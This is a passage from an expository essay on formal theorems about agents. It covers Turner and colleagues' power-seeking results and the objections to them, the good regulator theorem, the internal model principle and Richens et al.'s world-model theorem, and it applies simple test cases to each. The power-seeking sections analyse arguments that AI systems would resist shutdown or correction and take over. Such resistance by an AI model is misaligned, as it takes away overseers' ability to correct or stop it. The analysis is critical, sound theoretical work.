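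An asymptotically optimal agent can't simply avoid traps, because any of them might contain a large reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that if no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever, then for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any given event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. For an advanced agent in the real world, losing that ability would mean losing most of its other abilities too.

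Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. How many agents this guarantee rules out depends on the mentor. If the mentor always goes Left, an agent that learns nothing and always goes Left would do as well.

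## The claim that most goals favor gaining power

AIXI's intelligence score averages over environments, so it depends on how much weight each one gets. The claim that most goals favor gaining power instead keeps the environment fixed and counts reward functions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any goal. Researchers often cite this idea, called instrumental convergence, as a reason to expect advanced AI systems to resist being switched off.

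*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) presents the first formal theory of this tendency. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. What the result rules out depends on how one counts reward functions.

### Counting permutations

Suppose a robot starts in a hallway. If it goes left, it enters room A and stays there forever. If it goes right, it reaches a junction, chooses room B or room C, and stays there forever. The robot maximizes its average reward over an endless run, so only the reward of its final room matters.

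There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three rooms. Room A has the highest reward in two of them, so going left is optimal in those two and going right is optimal in the other four.

The proof of the general result works by swapping states. Whenever left is the only optimal choice, A has the highest reward. Exchanging the rewards of A and B then makes right the only optimal choice. Each reward assignment that favors left therefore has its own counterpart that favors right, so right is the only optimal choice at least as often as left. The swap works because the endings on the right include a copy of the ending on the left, with B in place of A.

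Turner and colleagues call the set of all permutations of a reward function its orbit. Suppose the endings available after one action contain such a copy of those available after another, and the agent's remaining options lead to other endings. Then in every orbit, at least as many reward functions strictly favor the first action as the second. This holds whatever the reward values are. With rewards of 1, 0 and 0, going right is strictly better in two of the three permutations. With 1, 1 and 0, it is strictly better in one and tied in two.

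The robot must also be farsighted. For agents that discount later rewards, the copy has to match the whole sequence of visits to states, which happens in fewer environments. An agent that cares only about its next step would compare room A with the junction, and neither direction would have an advantage.

The result applies to shutdown because models often represent it as a single state that the agent can never leave. If a robot can settle in any of 1,000 states, then each one, including "switched off", is best in only 1 of every 1,000 permutations of distinct rewards. Turner and colleagues note that a robot would also tend not to stay in one particular spot in the middle of a room. But it can pass through that spot on its way elsewhere, whereas it has to avoid the switched-off state altogether.

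They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward of s, V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can expect from s onward, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The average runs over a distribution of reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, room A has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two draws.

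A counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows that it is not true by definition that optimal policies tend to seek power in this sense. From one position the agent can settle in any of three states, and from another in only two of those three, so the positions have powers of 3/4 and 2/3. With random rewards, heading for the more powerful position is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour on the way to the two states that both positions can reach. So although most goals favor the larger of two separate sets of endings, they don't always favor the position with more power.

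### How many states is room A?

The count can change if we describe the same building differently. Suppose we treat three spots in room A as separate states, so that there are five end states and 120 ways to assign five distinct rewards to them. The best state is on the left in 72 assignments and on the right in 48, so most assignments favor going left. The claim that most goals favor going right therefore fails the relabeling test unless something fixes how the building is divided into states.

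We can also make the two sides equal. Suppose the robot's second step is to press one of two buttons. At the junction, the buttons lead to B and C, but in room A they do nothing. If the state includes a record of the button pressed, each side has two endings, and left wins in 12 of 24 assignments. A critic quoted in Turner's essay *MDPs are not subjective* makes this point with the example of a student who blogs about every action, though nobody reads the blog. If the blog is part of the state, every state has the same power. Reward functions that can depend on such a record can favor any sequence of actions, as Shah's utility function on histories can.

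Turner replies that the states aren't a matter of choice. An agent's design determines which inputs it receives and which actions it can take, and the world determines what happens after each action. Saying that the "game over" state in Pac-Man is really 5 googolplex different states makes a false claim about how the agent's program represents the game. Turner concedes that if the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to make the agent die immediately.

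Facts about the robot can decide between the two descriptions of room A. If its sensors give the same reading at all three spots, room A is one state. If the readings differ, it matters whether the robot can choose its spot. Suppose a draft pushes it to one of the three at random. With rewards from 1 to 5, going left is then optimal in only 36 of 120 assignments, because the robot's expected reward is the average of the three, not the best one. Likewise, a robot that is switched off presses no buttons, so a real record of its button presses wouldn't keep creating new states after shutdown.

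The count also depends on whether the three spots can have different rewards. If they always have the same reward, right again wins in 4 of 6 assignments. The robot's design doesn't determine which case applies. Its camera may produce a different image at each spot, but someone who wants it to fetch coffee has no reason to reward one spot more than another.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) turns this problem into a dilemma. Suppose we replace the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most permutations favor entering it. Anyone who trusts the count should then conclude that we can make AI systems safe by teaching them about Dreamland. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike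 and value them similarly. But then we can't predict much about what the agent will do from the number of states, and we have no reason to expect it to avoid shutdown just because shutdown is only one state.

### Agents that aren't optimal

Real systems rarely act optimally, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the argument doesn't require optimality. It requires only a decision procedure that we can redirect by changing a parameter, such as a reward function. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable in the hallway if some swap of rewards turns every assignment that makes left more likely than right into one that makes right more likely than left.

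The table shows how several procedures behave across the six assignments of the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to single rooms.

| How the robot picks its final room | Right likelier | Equal | Left likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest reward | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The lowest reward | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The better of two rooms sampled at random | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Better rooms with higher probability (proportional to e^reward) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
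| At random among rooms with a reward of at least 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random among all rooms | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always room A, like a rock | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The results also cover quantilizers, which choose at random from the best fraction of their plans, and agents trained by reinforcement learning, under certain assumptions about the training.

The rock in the last row isn't retargetable, because changing the rewards doesn't change where it goes. The conclusion is also false of it, so the claim passes the rock test and excludes something. (A rock that always rolled right would meet the condition trivially, since no assignment makes left likelier.)

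The claim fails the other tests. A robot that looks up a stored answer for each of the six assignments behaves exactly like one that plans. A thermostat-like device with a dial that selects the room goes right on two of its three settings. Choosing a room at random makes going right more likely than going left in all six assignments, which no other procedure in the table does. So a tendency to go right isn't evidence that a system has goals, since it can arise just because more rooms are on the right.

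### From many goals to one system

Suppose a company gives each of 600 robots one of the six assignments at random. If the robots act optimally, about 400 will go right. If the company instead gives every robot a reward function that favors room A, all 600 will go left. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which counts permutations regardless of which ones robots are given. To predict what a trained system will do, we also need a premise about which goals its training is likely to produce.

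Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions in an orbit may be more likely in practice than others, since designers usually try to specify a good one. They also note that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad argues that permuting an agent's values is a poor guide to how that agent will behave, or even to how easily it could have turned out differently. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping is best in only 6 of the 24 permutations of these values, but that doesn't mean the person was lucky to turn out decent. Adding more crimes to the list would lower the fraction further without making the person more dangerous.

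The best reply is that training can go wrong in many places. Suppose designers want a robot to accept shutdown, and it has 99 other options. For each option, there is a 99 percent chance that training makes the robot value it less than shutdown. If the errors are independent, the chance that shutdown beats all 99 options is 0.99^99, or about 37 percent. In that case, more options do make the robot more dangerous, even though training rarely fails on any one of them. But if the robot gets all 99 comparisons right when it understands what the designers want, and all of them wrong when it doesn't, the chance stays at 99 percent. Thorstad's example is plausible because a person who rejects robbery usually rejects blackmail for similar reasons. So the disagreement is partly about whether errors in a system's values are independent or have a common cause, which the theorem doesn't address.

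Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is much less than disempowering humanity. An agent has more power in the formal sense when it is better able to achieve its goals, which could include saving the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Turner's views have changed. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), made the strongest version of the case. It predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system an incentive to take over the world, and that such a system would very probably resist correction. It also proved that the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. In the hallway example, going right is the better choice in two thirds of the permutations when it leads to two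 rooms, and in 99 percent when it leads to 99 rooms.

Turner has since written that the original paper is badly mistaken in treating reward as a trained agent's goal. Reward shapes an agent's behavior during training, but the agent need not care about reward afterward. Turner now considers the focus on optimal policies misleading and thinks the paper on retargetability is more likely to apply to realistic systems. By September 2024, Turner was less pessimistic about the technical problem of aligning AI systems with human goals.

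### Random desires and absolute power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and still finds only weak biases toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, and allow more choices later. A bias toward a choice means only that the choice is more likely than it would be if all the options were equally likely, so with ten options, a probability of 11 percent would count. Gallow finds no general bias toward surviving, acquiring resources or developing technology.

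Gallow also distinguishes between the value of having something and the rationality of pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help with many goals, but most people don't try to become one because trying would take time and might fail. In a discussion of a draft, Gallow answered critics of drawing desires at random by asking which other distribution over desires they had in mind. The question applies to anyone who says that most goals favor power, since "most" has no meaning without a way to measure the goals.

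Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to assume as little as possible about the distribution over utility functions. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no utility function, and give probability zero to complete indifference. An agent's options are lotteries over outcomes. If position A offers every lottery that position B offers and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose A than B. If A also lets the agent shift the probabilities slightly in every direction from any lottery in B, the agent chooses A with probability 1.

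These two results don't rely on relabeled copies, so regrouping the states threatens them less. If one key opens every door that another key opens, plus some others, that remains true however we divide the rooms. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can still do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. When Tarsney allows relabeled copies, as Turner and colleagues do, the result guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set of options as the smaller one.

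Most real choices open some options and close others, and a random agent's preference between them can depend on what kind of goals it has. Suppose there are three outcomes. The first option lets the agent eliminate any one outcome and get each of the other two with probability 1/2. The second lets it choose one outcome to have probability 3/5, while the others get 1/5 each. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 3/5 rather than 1/2. Either kind of goal can be distributed symmetrically over the outcomes, so symmetry doesn't determine which option gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents in all such cases.

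Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents pursue power by default, but doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals. One agent's power also doesn't always come at the expense of others. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would all go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. The results are most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is attractive for almost any goal. The results may be less useful for predicting behavior in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and can mean giving up a quiet life.

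## The claim that every good regulator is a model

Theorems about power concern what an agent does, but other theorems concern what an agent must contain. One of the oldest of these comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a much weaker result than their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, suggests. They concluded that engineers have to model whatever they want to control, and that a brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings to regulate successfully and efficiently. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and robotics still cite the theorem as proof that intelligent behavior requires an internal model, as Thobani (2024) documents in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*.

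### What the theorem proves

In the theorem, a disturbance S occurs, the regulator makes a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is a set of probabilities for each response, given each disturbance. It is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

H(Z) = sum over outcomes z of p(z) × log₂(1/p(z))

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is 0 if one outcome is certain, and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely.

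Suppose someone wants to keep a bicycle dry, and sun, rain and storms are equally likely.

| Weather (S) | Leave it in the yard | Cover it with a sheet | Put it in the shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | dry | dry | dry |
| Rain | wet | dry | dry |
| Storm | wet | wet | dry |

Suppose the owner uses the shed in sun and rain, but in a storm tosses a coin to choose between the sheet and the shed. The bicycle then gets wet with probability 1/6, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. Always choosing the shed in a storm reduces the entropy to 0. Similarly, in the general proof, a regulator that mixes two responses leading to different outcomes can always lower the entropy by shifting probability toward the outcome that is already more likely overall. So an optimal regulator never mixes responses to the same disturbance that lead to different outcomes.

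An optimal regulator may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. In rain, for example, the owner could toss a coin to choose between the sheet and the shed. Conant and Ashby call such regulators unnecessarily complex. Without the coin toss, only one response to each disturbance remains, so the responses of the simplest optimal regulators are a function of S. Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

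The first step of the proof has content because it rules out an owner who gambles in a storm. The second has almost none, since "simplest" means only that the regulator doesn't choose at random when the choice makes no difference. Thobani adds that a regulator without randomness isn't necessarily simpler to build.

### A model with one state

Always using the shed is optimal, and it is a constant function of the weather, so the owner never needs to look outside. This "model" has a single state, which carries no information about the weather. Thobani gives the example of a golfer on ground that slopes so that every putt goes in. The golfer can hold the putter at 63 degrees wherever the hole is, and the angle still counts as a model of the hole's location.

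The theorem's conclusion fails the rock test, because a rock's response is also a function of the weather, though a constant one. It fails the lookup-table test too, since any function from three kinds of weather to three responses is a table with three entries. It passes the random-policy test, because a coin-tosser's response is not a function of the weather.

Entropy also doesn't measure whether the outcome is good. If we replace sun with drizzle, a bicycle in the yard always gets wet. The outcome of leaving it there then has an entropy of 0, so by this standard the yard is as good as the shed. Thobani mentions a possible defense, which is that keeping the outcome within a narrow range is the hard part, while the designer can choose the range.

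Conant and Ashby saw part of the problem. After reviewing many definitions of "model" and "isomorphism", they remarked that one could seemingly make almost any assertion, including their title, true by adjusting the definitions. They believed their case was still worth stating.

John Baez, a mathematical physicist, wrote in 2016 that he got stuck on the paper because it doesn't clearly state the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, called the title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He noted that the proof lets the regulator observe S directly, so a device that just copies its input would count as a model. If the regulator instead sees only a forecast that reveals the weather, its simplest optimal responses depend on the weather but not on who presents the forecast. Even then, the regulator only has to act as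 if it had worked out the weather internally. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version for regulators that know the disturbance only imperfectly.

Another objection is that a thermostat regulates without modeling the weather. It measures the room's temperature, which is the outcome Z, and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation. They consider it inferior because the regulator can correct an error only after it occurs, so the entropy can't reach 0. A cow does better because its skin senses cold air and its body produces more heat before its blood cools. This comparison shows that some regulators can do better than a thermostat, but not that a thermostat needs a model. One could also treat the current room temperature as S and apply the theorem one step at a time. The "model" is then the rule "if cold, heat",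 and Wentworth agrees that the theorem is trivial for feedback control.

### Remembering for an unknown task

Wentworth's repair makes the regulator store information before it knows what it will need. The regulator first observes X and keeps a summary M. It then learns Y, which determines the "game" it has to play, and it must choose its response using only M and Y.

Suppose a trader hears one of two presenters announce tomorrow's chance of rain, which is a multiple of 10 percent from 0 to 100. She may write a short note but can't hear the forecast again. Later, someone offers her a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it rains, at a price of 5, 15, 25, ..., or 95 cents. To maximize her expected profit, she should buy whenever the chance of rain in percent exceeds the price in cents.

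If she knew the price would be 55 cents, two different notes would be enough, "buy" and "don't buy". But if any of the ten prices is possible, she needs 11 notes. Forecasts of 30 and 40 percent, for example, require different decisions at 35 cents. Her note doesn't need to include the presenter's name, because the name never affects the decision.

The general theorem has two main conditions. The tasks must be varied enough that whenever two observations imply different probabilities for S, some task has different best responses to them. The summary M must contain no more information than optimal play requires. M is then a model of S in the sense that it is the same for two observations exactly when they imply the same probabilities for S.

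This version excludes far more than the original. Anything with a single state, such as a rock, fails, and so does a trader who notes only "probably dry" or "probably wet". A trader who also records the presenter's name plays optimally but stores too much. However, the theorem doesn't apply to regulators that know their task in advance, or to thermostats, which can measure the temperature again whenever they act.

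The repaired theorem still fails the lookup-table test, because a table with 110 entries, one for each combination of note and price, would satisfy it. The trader's note could even be a list of her answers, since "Buy at 5, 15 and 25 cents, but not at higher prices" contains the same information as "30 percent". So the theorem requires the regulator to store certain information but not to reason with it. That information is also only about the state of the weather, whereas the theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns how an environment responds to actions.

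*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that such results follow almost immediately from the basic statistical fact that a probability distribution is the most compact complete summary of what observations reveal about an outcome. It adds that maximizing utility requires modeling only the utility. Wentworth fully agreed with this assessment of the original theorem and at least somewhat agreed about his own version.

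### Beliefs that an observer attributes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) replace the claim that a regulator *is* a model with the claim that an observer can interpret it as *having* one. Their theorem applies to every good regulator, including those that can't fully observe their environment and organisms that regulate their own bodies.

An observer chooses a good set, which contains the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

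Suppose a room warms by 1 degree a minute when its heater is on and cools by 1 degree a minute when the heater is off. A thermostat reads the temperature every minute. It switches the heater on at 19 degrees or below and off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the good set is every combination of heater state and temperature in which the temperature is from 19 to 21 degrees, the regulating set has four members: on at 19, on at 20, off at 20 and off at 21.

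The observer can now attribute beliefs to the thermostat. In each of its states, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that the regulating set pairs with it:

belief(x) = all environment states y for which (x, y) is in the regulating set

The thermostat believes that the temperature is 19 or 20 degrees when the heater is on, and 20 or 21 degrees when the heater is off.

| Heater | Belief | Next reading | Heater then | New belief |
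|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 or 20 | 20 | on | 19 or 20 |
| On | 19 or 20 | 21 | off | 20 or 21 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | 20 | off | 20 or 21 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | 19 | on | 19 or 20 |

Virgo and colleagues call a belief map consistent if the new belief always includes every environment state that is still possible given the old belief, the action and the new reading. The new belief may also include other states, because the agent is allowed to forget. In the first row, the only temperature still possible is 20, but the thermostat's new belief also allows 19.

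According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when it has a consistent belief map in which at least one of its states has a non-empty belief and, in every state, everything it believes possible counts as success. The proof is short because the belief map and the regulating set are the same list of pairs. If no pair leads out of the set, the new belief always includes the environment's actual next state, which is what consistency requires. The other two properties correspond to the regulating set being non-empty and lying within the good set.

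The conclusion therefore restates the premise and excludes exactly the same systems. If we already know that the thermostat can keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees, the theorem adds nothing to what we know about how it works.

How much the premise excludes depends on the good set. If everything counts as success, every agent is a good regulator, much as every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. Suppose only being in Left counts as success in the two-room world. "Go left" is a good regulator, and so is "always stay", because it remains in Left if it starts there. "Always switch" and "go right" aren't, and a coin-tosser wouldn't be either, since it might leave Left at any step.

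### The doorstop and the detective

Virgo and colleagues apply the rock test to their own theorem, using a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state and does nothing, yet it achieves its goal of holding a door open, so by the theorem it has a model. The model can be complicated, because the door may move in complicated ways. But the doorstop always has the same belief, that the door is in some state in the regulating set. That belief is consistent because the door never leaves the set.

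They contrast the doorstop with a detective, who searches for clues and questions witnesses to eliminate possibilities until only the culprit is left. A detective with three suspects might start by believing that any of them could be guilty, then rule out one because of an alibi and another because of a footprint. These beliefs depend on what the detective finds out, so the model the theorem attributes to the detective would reflect the detective's real knowledge.

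The theorem's defenders can say that the doorstop isn't a counterexample, because any theorem that attributes a model to every good regulator has to cover doorstops too. Virgo and colleagues cover them by allowing trivial models. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that engineers build a model first, since there are other ways to design a good regulator.

They add that a model depends on the observer as much as on the system. The observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which regulating set to use. Different observers can therefore attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. This approach follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals. The patterns in the system's behavior that make an interpretation possible are real, so the choice of interpretation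 is not arbitrary.

This is a good defense of the theorem, but it means that we learn little about a system from knowing it has a model until we know how trivial the model is. Virgo and colleagues describe models as more or less trivial but don't define a scale. One simple scale is the number of different beliefs a system has. The doorstop has one, the thermostat has two, and the detective has more, so the claim that a system has at least two different beliefs excludes the doorstop.

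But suppose we replace the thermostat with a timer that has no sensor and switches the heater on and off in alternate minutes. If the heater comes on when the room is at 19 degrees, the temperature alternates between 19 and 20. If it comes on at 20, the temperature alternates between 20 and 21. The timer has the same largest regulating set as the thermostat, so it has the same two beliefs. Yet the thermostat can bring a room at 15 degrees back into range, while the timer would keep it near 15.

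We could also require beliefs to depend on the sensor's readings. This excludes the timer, but a doorstop with a camera that records the door's position would still pass, even though the recordings don't help hold the door.

It is better to choose a task that no constant response can accomplish. For example, a heater that is always on or always off takes the room out of range within three minutes. Any good regulator of this room must therefore have at least two different beliefs, which excludes every doorstop but not the timer. This claim has content, but the content comes from the room, and the claim doesn't hold for good regulators in general.

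### The internal model principle

Control theory has its own version of the claim, the internal model principle, which requires the controller to be able to run without input, much like the timer. Suppose a car needs 10 extra units of force to keep its speed on a long hill. A cruise control that adds 2 units for every kilometer per hour of error settles about 5 kilometers per hour too slow, because it adds no force when there is no error. A controller that keeps a running total of its errors can build up to 10 units and hold that force when the error is zero, so it can generate a constant force to match the constant slope.

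*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* sketches a proof about linear systems that have to track a signal. Under certain conditions, the error goes to zero only if the mathematical description of the controller and the controlled system together contains the signal as a factor. This claim has a lot of content, because it excludes the first cruise control and every doorstop on the hill. But it applies only when the error has to vanish completely, and a driver may not mind going slightly too slowly.

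*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more abstract version with four assumptions. The "plant" is whatever the controller acts on, such as the car.

- The environment runs on its own, and the controller can observe the plant's full state.
- Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
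- In the target states, the controller's next state depends only on its current state, not on what it observes.
- Once the system has settled, each environment state occurs with only one state of the whole system.

These assumptions are much stronger than those of Virgo and colleagues. The thermostat violates the third assumption because it keeps using its readings, and the timer violates the second because it can't correct a bad start. Baltieri and colleagues note that many control strategies violate the third, including those that must react to noise to stay within a margin of error. They also find the fourth assumption hard to motivate.

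Under the first three assumptions, the controller is a model of the whole system, including itself. This means that some function maps the system's states to the controller's states, and applying it before or after a time step gives the same result. With the fourth assumption, the controller is also a model of the environment alone. Baltieri and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret such a controller as having consistent beliefs, but the beliefs attached to different controller states never overlap, and observations don't affect how they change. The definition of a model still allows trivial cases, in which the controller's state carries no information about anything else.

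The control theorist W. M. Wonham's version excludes constant controllers in a changing environment by assuming detectability, meaning that the full sequence of controller states reveals where the system started. Two environment states then can't share a controller state, because a controller that runs by itself would produce the same sequence after both. A commenter on *The Internal Model Principle* (2025), which explains this proof, objected that the proof seems to assume its conclusion. The author largely agreed, but added that the theorem's proponents also claim that real controllers satisfy the assumptions. If detectability fails, we can restore it by merging the environment states that the controller doesn't distinguish, but this sometimes leaves only one state, which makes the model trivial again.

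Thobani shows that even this version fails the rock test. Suppose high and low waves alternate on a beach. If the first wave is high, it throws a radioactive rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock then stays where it is, so its location and radioactive decay act as the dial and clock in Chalmers's example. Its location shows whether the first wave was high or low, and its radioactivity shows how many waves have come since, so together they determine the current wave. We can therefore group the rock's states into "high" and "low" so that they always match the waves.

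The grouping is useful for predicting waves only if we can recognize the two groups without looking at the sea. Thobani proposes that a real model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behavior. The rock doesn't use its states for anything, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

*Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* (2025) suggests requiring a causal link as well. Two accurate clocks in different towns model each other by the principle's definition, but if someone breaks one, the other keeps going. A controller with a real model of its environment should update the model when someone changes the environment. But this requirement conflicts with an assumption the proof needs, that the controller ignores its observations in the target states.

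## The claim that general agents contain world models

The good regulator theorem is about a single task, for which a constant response can be enough. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can pursue many goals in the same environment. It proves that anyone who knows what such an agent would do for each goal can work out approximately how the environment responds to every action. This is a weaker claim than the word "contain" suggests. Rocks, thermostats and coin-tossers don't meet the theorem's premise, and some agents that are perfect at simpler goals don't satisfy its conclusion.

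### Agents that take instructions

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, and they never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, so it can't be permanently trapped, as AIXI can. A world model is a set of estimates of these transition probabilities, each with a limit on its error.

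The agent follows a goal-conditioned policy, which gives an action for every combination of a history and a goal. The simplest goals are to be in a particular state or take a particular action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are ordered sequences of these, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is the depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

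The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible policy for the same goal. If the best policy succeeds 80 percent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must succeed at least 72 percent of the time. The theorem applies to agents that meet this standard for every goal up to depth n.

### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose the door between the two rooms sticks, so that switching takes a robot from Left to Right with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it in Left. We don't know this number, but we can give the robot goals and ask what it would do first. Each goal offers two alternatives:

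- Stay now, and then reach Right at most k times in ten later attempts to switch out of Left.
- Switch now, and then reach Right more than k times in ten later attempts.

The robot's first action commits it to one alternative. After each success it has to return to Left for the next attempt, and it can always get there eventually. Its chance of achieving the goal is therefore the same as the chance of winning a bet on ten tosses of a biased coin.

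| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | switch |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | switch |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | stay |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | stay |

An optimal robot changes its answer between k = 6 and k = 7, so the probability must be between about 0.64 and 0.74. We can ask similar questions about every combination of state, action and next state, and the answers together give a world model.

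A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 might still switch at k = 7, because 38 percent is more than 60 percent of 62 percent, so its answers would determine the probability less precisely. More attempts make the answers more precise but also make the goals deeper. A goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21, one for the first action and two for each attempt.

### The error bound

For a transition with probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the recovered estimate is at most

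√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives the bound for a probability of 0.5.

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 5,001 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| any | 1 | infinite |

At a depth of 2, the bound is almost uninformative even for a perfect agent, because guessing 0.5 for any probability is never off by more than 0.5. At a failure rate of 1, every policy meets the premise and the bound is infinite. Between these extremes, the bound tightens as the premise gets stricter.

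In the fourth row, the agent can fail at nine tenths of what is achievable and still reveal the probability to within 0.03. This is possible because, with 2,500 attempts, the number of successes is almost certain to be close to its average. For most values of k, one alternative is therefore nearly certain and the other nearly impossible, so even a poor agent has to choose correctly.

The agent may still know little about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error bound for a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.007. This is more than six times the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

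### How the claim does on the tests

The claim passes the rock test. The simplest goals include "stay now" and "switch now", and a system that always does the same thing never achieves one of them, so its failure rate is 1. A thermostat has the same problem, even one with a dial for choosing among several temperatures, because it can't follow an instruction to turn the heater off now in a cold room.

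A coin-tosser also does badly. It achieves the goal "switch ten times in a row" once in 1,024 tries, so its failure rate is at least 0.999. The theorem covers only policies that don't randomize, so a fairer random comparison is a table of fixed answers chosen by coin toss. Such a table has a 1 in 2,048 chance of answering all 11 questions about the sticky door correctly (for k from 0 to 10), and a complete world model also requires correct answers about other transitions.

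The conclusion also doesn't hold for every agent that is good at something. Richens and colleagues prove that it fails for myopic agents, whose goals all concern the next state. Given the goal "be in Right next", an optimal myopic robot takes whichever action is more likely to lead there. That choice reveals which of the two probabilities is at least as large, but not how large either one is. If the actions have identical effects, every choice is optimal, so the robot's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. No procedure can therefore put limits on a transition probability from such a robot's policy.

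A weaker conclusion, that successful behavior carries *some* information about the environment, is much easier to prove. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that is optimal for a single non-constant reward function on states. They assume that all possible transition probabilities are initially equally likely. Learning which deterministic policy is optimal then gives exactly as many bits of information about the environment as the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions.

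In the two-room world, this comes to 2 bits. Each of the four policies is optimal in a quarter of the possible environments, so learning which one is optimal rules out the other three quarters. This includes "always stay", which is how a rock behaves. The information comes from knowing that the policy is optimal, because a rock would behave the same way in any environment. Richens and colleagues likewise must assume that the agent is competent before they can read its answers as facts about the environment.

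The relabeling test gives a mixed result. Renaming the states in both the goals and the model changes nothing of substance. But if we merge Left and Right into a single state, every action leads to that state with probability 1. A program that merely carries out instructions such as "stay, then switch" is then optimal for every goal, and it contains a perfect model of a world whose state never changes. How much the claim rules out therefore depends on which states we use to express the goals, so we have to fix these in advance.

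### Determined by behavior or represented inside

Suppose we replace the robot with a lookup table that stores the best action for every history and goal up to some depth. The table meets the premise, so by the theorem it contains a world model. For the questions about the sticky door, the entry is "switch" in seven cases, for k from 0 to 6, and "stay" in the other four. Dividing the number of "switch" entries by ten gives the estimate 0.7. But no part of the table predicts the next state from a state and an action, and the table never plans.

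The claim thus fails the lookup-table test, at least until someone limits the table's size. "Contain" means that the policy *determines* the transition probabilities, so someone with access to all the answers can calculate them, but the agent need not *represent* them in an internal component that it consults. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this among the paper's limitations. They say the theorem establishes a model "encoded in the agent's policy", but not that the agent uses it in any particular way, such as for planning. They also decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows.

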